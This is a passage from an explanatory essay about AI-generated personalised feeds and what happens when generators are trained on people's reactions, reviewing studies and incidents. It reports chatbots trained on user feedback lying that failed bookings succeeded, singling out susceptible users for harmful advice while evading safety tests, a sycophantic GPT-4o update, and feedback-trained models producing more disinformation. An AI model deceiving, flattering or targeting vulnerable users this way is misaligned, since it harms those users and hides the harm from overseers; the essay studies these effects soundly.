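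People who make content have goals besides engagement, and these sometimes conflict with it, as BuzzFeed's complaint to Facebook suggests. They also need an audience large enough to justify their effort, which keeps most of them from making something for one person's worst habit. A generator has no reputation to protect, and replacing human creators with one removes a source of complaints about what the ranking rewards. Outsiders learned a good deal about Facebook's 2018 change from such complaints.

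Removing human creators has some benefits, since many of them are spammers. OpenAI argued that because its own model generated every Sora post, it could block harmful videos before they were made. A platform that only hosts uploads has to catch them afterwards. A company that generates its own content also finds it harder to argue that someone else is responsible for it, though that depends on law that courts have barely begun to apply to feeds.

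For researchers, the most important loss would be a common record of what people see. At present, if TikTok recommends a dangerous video, a journalist can find it, see how many people watched it and ask who made it. If each viewer gets a different version, researchers who audit the system with a test account see only what it made for that account. When everyone gets the same ad for a diet supplement, someone can find a false claim in it by checking the ad once. If instead one in every 1,000 versions contained a false claim, someone who checked 100 versions would have about a 10% chance of finding one, and would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

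Platforms could make up for this by keeping every version and letting researchers search them. Language models that can read every post on Instagram could read every generated one too. Researchers could still test for preference shifts by asking people with generated and ordinary feeds to rate the same set of clips, but they would need the company's help to find out what those people had been watching.

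### What holds it back

In early 2026, cost was still a serious obstacle to generating video for each viewer. Sacra estimates that a ten-second Sora clip cost about $1.30 to make. Meta took in $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 and had 3.6 billion daily users, which is about 18 cents per user per day. At Sora's price, one ten-second clip would use up a week of a user's advertising revenue. American users bring in far more, several hundred dollars a year each according to Zuckerberg in October, but even that would cover only about one clip a day.

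Estimates of Sora's total cost differ widely. Sacra gives $15 million a day, while *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports a loss of about $1 million a day. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips, or more than eleven for every daily user of the app at its peak. That seems too many, even allowing for clips made on the website or through other companies' software, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

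Prices for this kind of technology tend to fall fast. If a clip cost a hundredth as much, 18 cents would buy a little over two minutes of video per person per day. But generating 100 versions of each clip and choosing the best would bring the cost back to $1.30. Showing the same clip to 10,000 similar viewers would cost about a hundredth of a cent per viewer, even at Sora's price. So for some time, generated video is more likely to target groups than individuals, which would also leave more of a common record. Cost is less of an obstacle for advertising, because text and still images are much cheaper than video and a sale can be worth many dollars to an advertiser.

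Many people say they dislike synthetic content, but it's hard to tell from usage figures how much this matters. Sora's monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February, according to Sacra. People may have disliked the videos, but they may also have run into limits on how many they could make, lost interest once the novelty wore off, or gone back to the apps their friends used. Downloads also count new users, so they can fall while satisfied existing users keep using the app.

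An experiment could separate these reasons. A platform would replace a tenth of the recommended clips in some users' feeds with generated ones that its ranker scored equally highly. Half of those users would see the generated clips labelled as AI-made. If people skip the labelled clips more than the unlabelled ones, they dislike the idea of AI content. If they skip both more than the human-made clips, the ranker's scores miss something about the clips themselves. The experiment would need to run for several months because anything new, like Upworthy's headlines, draws attention for a while.

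Real people are probably a stronger attraction than invented ones. Sora was all generated video, yet its policy favoured posts from people the user knew, and one of its main features put users and their friends into the clips. Meta's advertisers seem to agree, since ads made in partnership with creators were bringing in more than $15 billion a year by October. Some creators will use AI in those ads, but advertisers are still paying for a person viewers recognise.

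People also stay on a platform partly because others watch the same things, as Bursztyn and colleagues' study of students suggests. If the system makes a video for one student, nobody else at school will have seen it or be able to bring it up. A feed of purely personal content might therefore be easier to quit than TikTok, because people who quit would not miss anything that others had seen. To compensate, the company would have to make the content itself more appealing.

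### Telling the feed what to make

Users can also try to steer what they see. Instagram's "Your Algo" page lets people write instructions for their recommendations in ordinary language, and Facebook's "Shape Your Feed" is similar. Sora let users adjust the ranking by describing what they were in the mood for, and parents could switch off personalisation or control continuous scrolling for their teenagers.

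These tools let a feed use stated preferences as well as clicks. The woman who couldn't get ADHD videos out of her TikTok feed by skipping them could write that she didn't want any more. A generator could make such requests more useful because it can meet one that no existing video satisfies, such as a slow explanation of dovetail joints without music or shouting.

Meta reported more than 80% retention among people who engaged with "Shape Your Feed". People who write instructions for their feed are probably keener to do so than most, so the figure is a poor guide to everyone else. Optional tools often have few users, as Allcott and colleagues found with apps that limit phone time.

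Zuckerberg said in January that Meta would soon understand people's goals and show each person content that helps them improve their lives in the ways they want. This is close to Ashton and Franklin's argument that a recommender should learn which changes its users would welcome. But the successes Meta reported in July were of a different kind, such as double-digit growth in time spent on Instagram and 9% growth in video time on Facebook. Time spent can rise whether or not the feed serves people's goals.

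If a recommender uses a request only to filter candidate videos, a person who asks for woodworking gets the woodworking videos with the highest predicted engagement. A generator optimising for the same score would make whichever woodworking videos kept that person watching longest, whether or not they taught any woodworking.

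## Experiments with AI systems trained on people's reactions

Meta has already trained a text generator on people's clicks, though only to write advertisements. Its ad tool suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decides which to use. For ten weeks in early 2024, the company randomly gave each of 34,849 American advertisers one of two versions of the model behind the tool. One had learned to imitate good examples, and the other, AdLlama, had also learned from past clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama's training.

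Advertisers had often run the same picture with several different texts. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as better. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to score texts so that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Finally, they adjusted the generator by reinforcement learning to maximise

score − β × drift from the original model − α × length

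where β and α set the size of the two penalties. The drift penalty keeps the generator close to the kind of writing the reward model can judge. They added the length penalty because the generator tended to write ads that were too long, possibly a small example of a generator exploiting its predictor's mistakes.

AdLlama raised the average click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also used 18.5% more versions of their text. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that do best, so part of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from.

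The Meta experiment was a single round of training on old data. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of generated ads back into the model, which would make it closed-loop generation. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another generator trained on online click rates, explicitly to beat the ad a person wrote for the same product. The Meta experiment is good evidence that training on reactions works on real people, but Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views and the number of ads, not whether the ads became less accurate.

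### Simulated audiences and false claims

El and Zou (2025) looked for such side effects in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 20 judges with different biographies, who compared two messages, commented on them and picked one.

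El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the messages that most judges preferred. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the judges' comments. After Qwen was trained with text feedback, its social media posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained version's posts.

A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. In the table, the before and after figures are for text feedback, and the averages cover both models and both methods. The judges in the second audience were described only by details such as age, education and income.

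| Flagged content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Average relative change, first audience | Average relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
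| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% | +71% | +9% |

The largest increase El and Zou report is in Qwen's disinformation, which rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57 under the same training. Misrepresentation and populism rose for both models with both methods and both audiences. The increase in populism is more dependable, because several of the increases in misrepresentation were smaller than the variation between repeated checks. The increase in populism is also consistent with European parties telling Facebook that harsh attacks succeeded after the 2018 ranking change.

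One of the false posts was about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, which the news article said had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model gave no number, while the trained one wrote that 80 had died. Perhaps it had learned that judges like specific details without learning to get them right. The judges saw only the posts, so they couldn't penalise the mistake. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might punish fabrication.

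El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), closely matching the simulated judges' preference. But misrepresentation barely changed in this model. In two of the three GPT-4o checks, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. So the study shows that people can prefer the output of a model trained on simulated reactions, but not that they prefer it when it is more deceptive.

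### Finding the users who reward bad advice

El and Zou's models wrote one message for the whole audience. A generator that has information about the person it is addressing can learn during training to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this a year earlier, also with simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

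The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Within a few rounds, a booking assistant was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, and a therapy chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

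At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

To see why training leads to this strategy, suppose susceptible users give a thumbs-up to 90% of harmful replies and 30% of responsible ones, while other users give one to 10% of harmful replies and 70% of responsible ones.

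| Strategy | Share of replies with a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Harmful replies to everyone | 11.6% |
| Responsible replies to everyone | 69.2% |
| Harmful replies to the susceptible 2% only | 70.4% |

Targeting susceptible users with harmful replies raises overall approval by only 1.2 percentage points, so a company watching its average ratings would see a slight improvement and not notice the harm. But in conversations with those users, harmful replies triple the approval rate, so training strongly reinforces them. The chatbot learned to do this without planning far ahead, since its training considered only one or two replies at a time.

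The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved test scores but barely reduced the harm. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases, but in others it changed the form of the harm. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

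The researchers wrote the rules by which users rewarded bad advice, so the results don't show how many real people would reward it. The descriptions of susceptible users also hinted that they were gullible, although the effect persisted with other cues. The same problems appeared in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, but even these are small by 2026 standards. A more capable model would probably be better at recognising susceptible people, but it might also be better at following an instruction not to exploit them.

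### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Five months after that study appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for this tendency to agree with and validate users.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

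Changing one weight in a model's training reward can reverse the order of two replies, just as it can reverse the order of two posts in a feed's ranking. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for enough, a flattering reply can score higher overall than an honest one that does better on the primary signal. A company can therefore make the model behave worse by adding a signal that seems useful in itself.

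Before the launch, OpenAI A/B tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Users' reactions therefore favoured the flattering version both in training and in the A/B test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. In its initial statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

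This update is the best-documented case of the problem in a widely used product, but it doesn't show which change caused the problem. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report how the update affected users.

### What flattery does to judgement

Experiments suggest that how much people like such a model is a poor guide to its value. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people.

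In the most realistic experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves as more in the right by about 1.0 points and were 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 0.5 points higher in quality and were 0.6 points more inclined to use it again.

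A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would therefore be training it to make people slightly more stubborn. However, some of the difference may come from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Participants also reported their intentions straight after one conversation, and intentions to apologise may not last.

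*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer trial that includes the missing comparisons. Researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. The three chatbot groups held 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions. The study found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. This is closer to a change in taste than a shift in someone's view of one quarrel, because it concerns how much people enjoy something outside the product. But the researchers chose topics involving unwise plans, such as neglecting sleep, so the effect may be weaker in everyday use.

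### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot acted as if it wanted to befriend its users. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. This gave them five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

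At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. At that rate, the gap would close after about six weeks of weekday conversations. So a company that trained on ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot later.

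People's attachment did not fade in the same way. The sadness they reported feeling when conversations ended rose over the month, slightly faster with the friendlier versions. At the end of the month, people who had used those versions were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future than people who had used the colder ones, after adjusting for their initial interest. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The friendlier versions did not improve emotional or social health.

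Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, the pattern that Gunschera and colleagues looked for in TikTok users and didn't find. The evidence for it is mixed. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The study also required them to keep using it, so it didn't measure how much they would have used it by choice. Over time, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, but random variation in the two measures would put about a quarter of people in that group. The comparison between the randomly assigned versions is more informative. It implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one.

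The increased interest in AI companionship is one of the clearest signs in these experiments that a generator's design can change what people say they want. But people who had never had a friendly conversation with an AI may instead have discovered that they enjoyed it. Following people after the conversations stopped might have helped to show how much of the change was habit, but Kirk and colleagues didn't do this.

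The researchers also set the chatbot's friendliness themselves rather than training it on people's reactions, so the trial shows how friendliness affects people but not whether optimisation would produce it. But people liked a moderately friendly version best, so training on their ratings would probably produce a moderately friendly chatbot. That version also produced the strongest attachment and the most interest in future companionship.

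### Loneliness and the choice of company

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of ordinary chatbot use with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) examines their loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, among other outcomes. The type of chatbot and conversation that people received made no significant difference, according to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026). People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial was supposed to use a chatbot daily, so comparing the groups can't show how using one differs from not using one.

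The trial also recorded whether participants would prefer to discuss personal matters with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that participants' preference shifted towards AI over the 28 days, but only when the conversations became personal.

Shi and colleagues also ran experiments in which people chose whether to tell a human or an AI about an emotional experience. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute conversation. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had originally wanted to.

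Random assignment makes this good evidence of cause, but it doesn't show that anyone's taste changed. People came with beliefs about how supportive and how judgemental an AI would be, and five minutes with one let them correct those beliefs. Someone who expected the AI to be cold and useless but found it supportive would reasonably choose it next time. As with cycling videos, exposure may have revealed a taste people already had instead of creating a new one. In either case, people could end up spending less time confiding in friends.

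### Persuasion and personalisation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could change people's opinions on 707 political issues, using 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using larger models had smaller effects.

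Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive worked by getting them to present more information, but also made that information less accurate. This evidence from real people supports El and Zou's concern. It also suggests that false claims don't reliably make a model less persuasive, at least in a conversation where checking takes effort.

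AI systems have continued to become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, unusually persuasive people and elite debaters, including four world champions. But changing someone's opinion about an issue such as a tax may not change which videos they want to watch.

How much tailoring helps depends on how much people differ. This may explain why the finding about tailoring seems to conflict with the earlier calculation that good prediction for each viewer matters more than an endless supply of versions. Suppose a system with a perfect predictor picks the best of 100 versions. If 90% of the variation in appeal is common to everyone, choosing separately for each person gains only 5% more than choosing one version for all. If only half is common, it gains 41% more.

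Personalisation may add little to political arguments, because a striking fact about the cost of a policy can sway many kinds of people. It probably matters more for entertainment. A video about dovetail joints delights one viewer and bores most others, however well made it is. Hackenburg and colleagues' result therefore gives little reason to expect personalisation to have a weak effect in a generated feed. Kirk and colleagues also found that giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, but a platform can learn much more from years of viewing than a chatbot can from a few chats.

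### From chatbots to generated feeds

Meta's click result should carry over to generated feeds almost unchanged, since it came from real people scrolling through Facebook. The loss of accuracy probably carries over to news, health advice and product claims, where viewers can't easily check what they see, but it matters less for videos meant only to entertain.

The targeting that Williams and colleagues found could occur in a feed only if the generator received information about the viewer. AdLlama rewrites an advertiser's text without using a viewer's profile, and a separate system selects who sees the result. A generator that made each clip from a person's viewing history would have the kind of information that Williams and colleagues' chatbot used, and usually far more of it.

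Attachment is the effect least likely to carry over from chatbots to generated clips. People told the chatbots about their lives and received replies, which clips don't give, and few people feel sad for a feed when they close it. But the appeal of generated clips could fade, as it did with the friendly chatbots. Viewers may tire of whatever holds their attention best in the first week, and a generator trained on immediate reactions would then keep making more of something they enjoy less and less.

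A direct test would compare four feeds for six months. The first would show ordinary posts. The second would show posts from a generator that stays fixed. The third would use the same generator but retrain it every week on how long people looked at each post. The fourth would retrain it every week on which posts people said, at the end of the week, they were glad to have seen. All four would use the same ranker. Comparing the second and third feeds would isolate the effect of training the generator on people's reactions. Using text and still images would keep the cost down.

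The researchers would need to train many generators separately, because each one is a single outcome of the training, however many people see its posts. In El and Zou's study, the same training made one model's posts less truthful and the other's more truthful, so a researcher who retrained only one model could have reached either conclusion. Splitting 4,000 people into 20 groups, each with its own generator, would show how much the results vary between generators.

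At the end of the trial and again a month later, all participants would choose from the same menu of human-made clips and rate them outside the app. Fact-checkers would compare the accuracy of posts from the fixed and retrained generators. No published trial seems to have combined these elements.

Even this design could miss harm to a small minority. If retraining moved 2% of people by one standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. Recruiting extra people who seem vulnerable would make the effect easier to detect, but would deliberately expose them to a system that might exploit them. It would be safer to give the retrained generators invented viewer profiles, including some of lonely or depressed people, and have reviewers read what the generators make for each.
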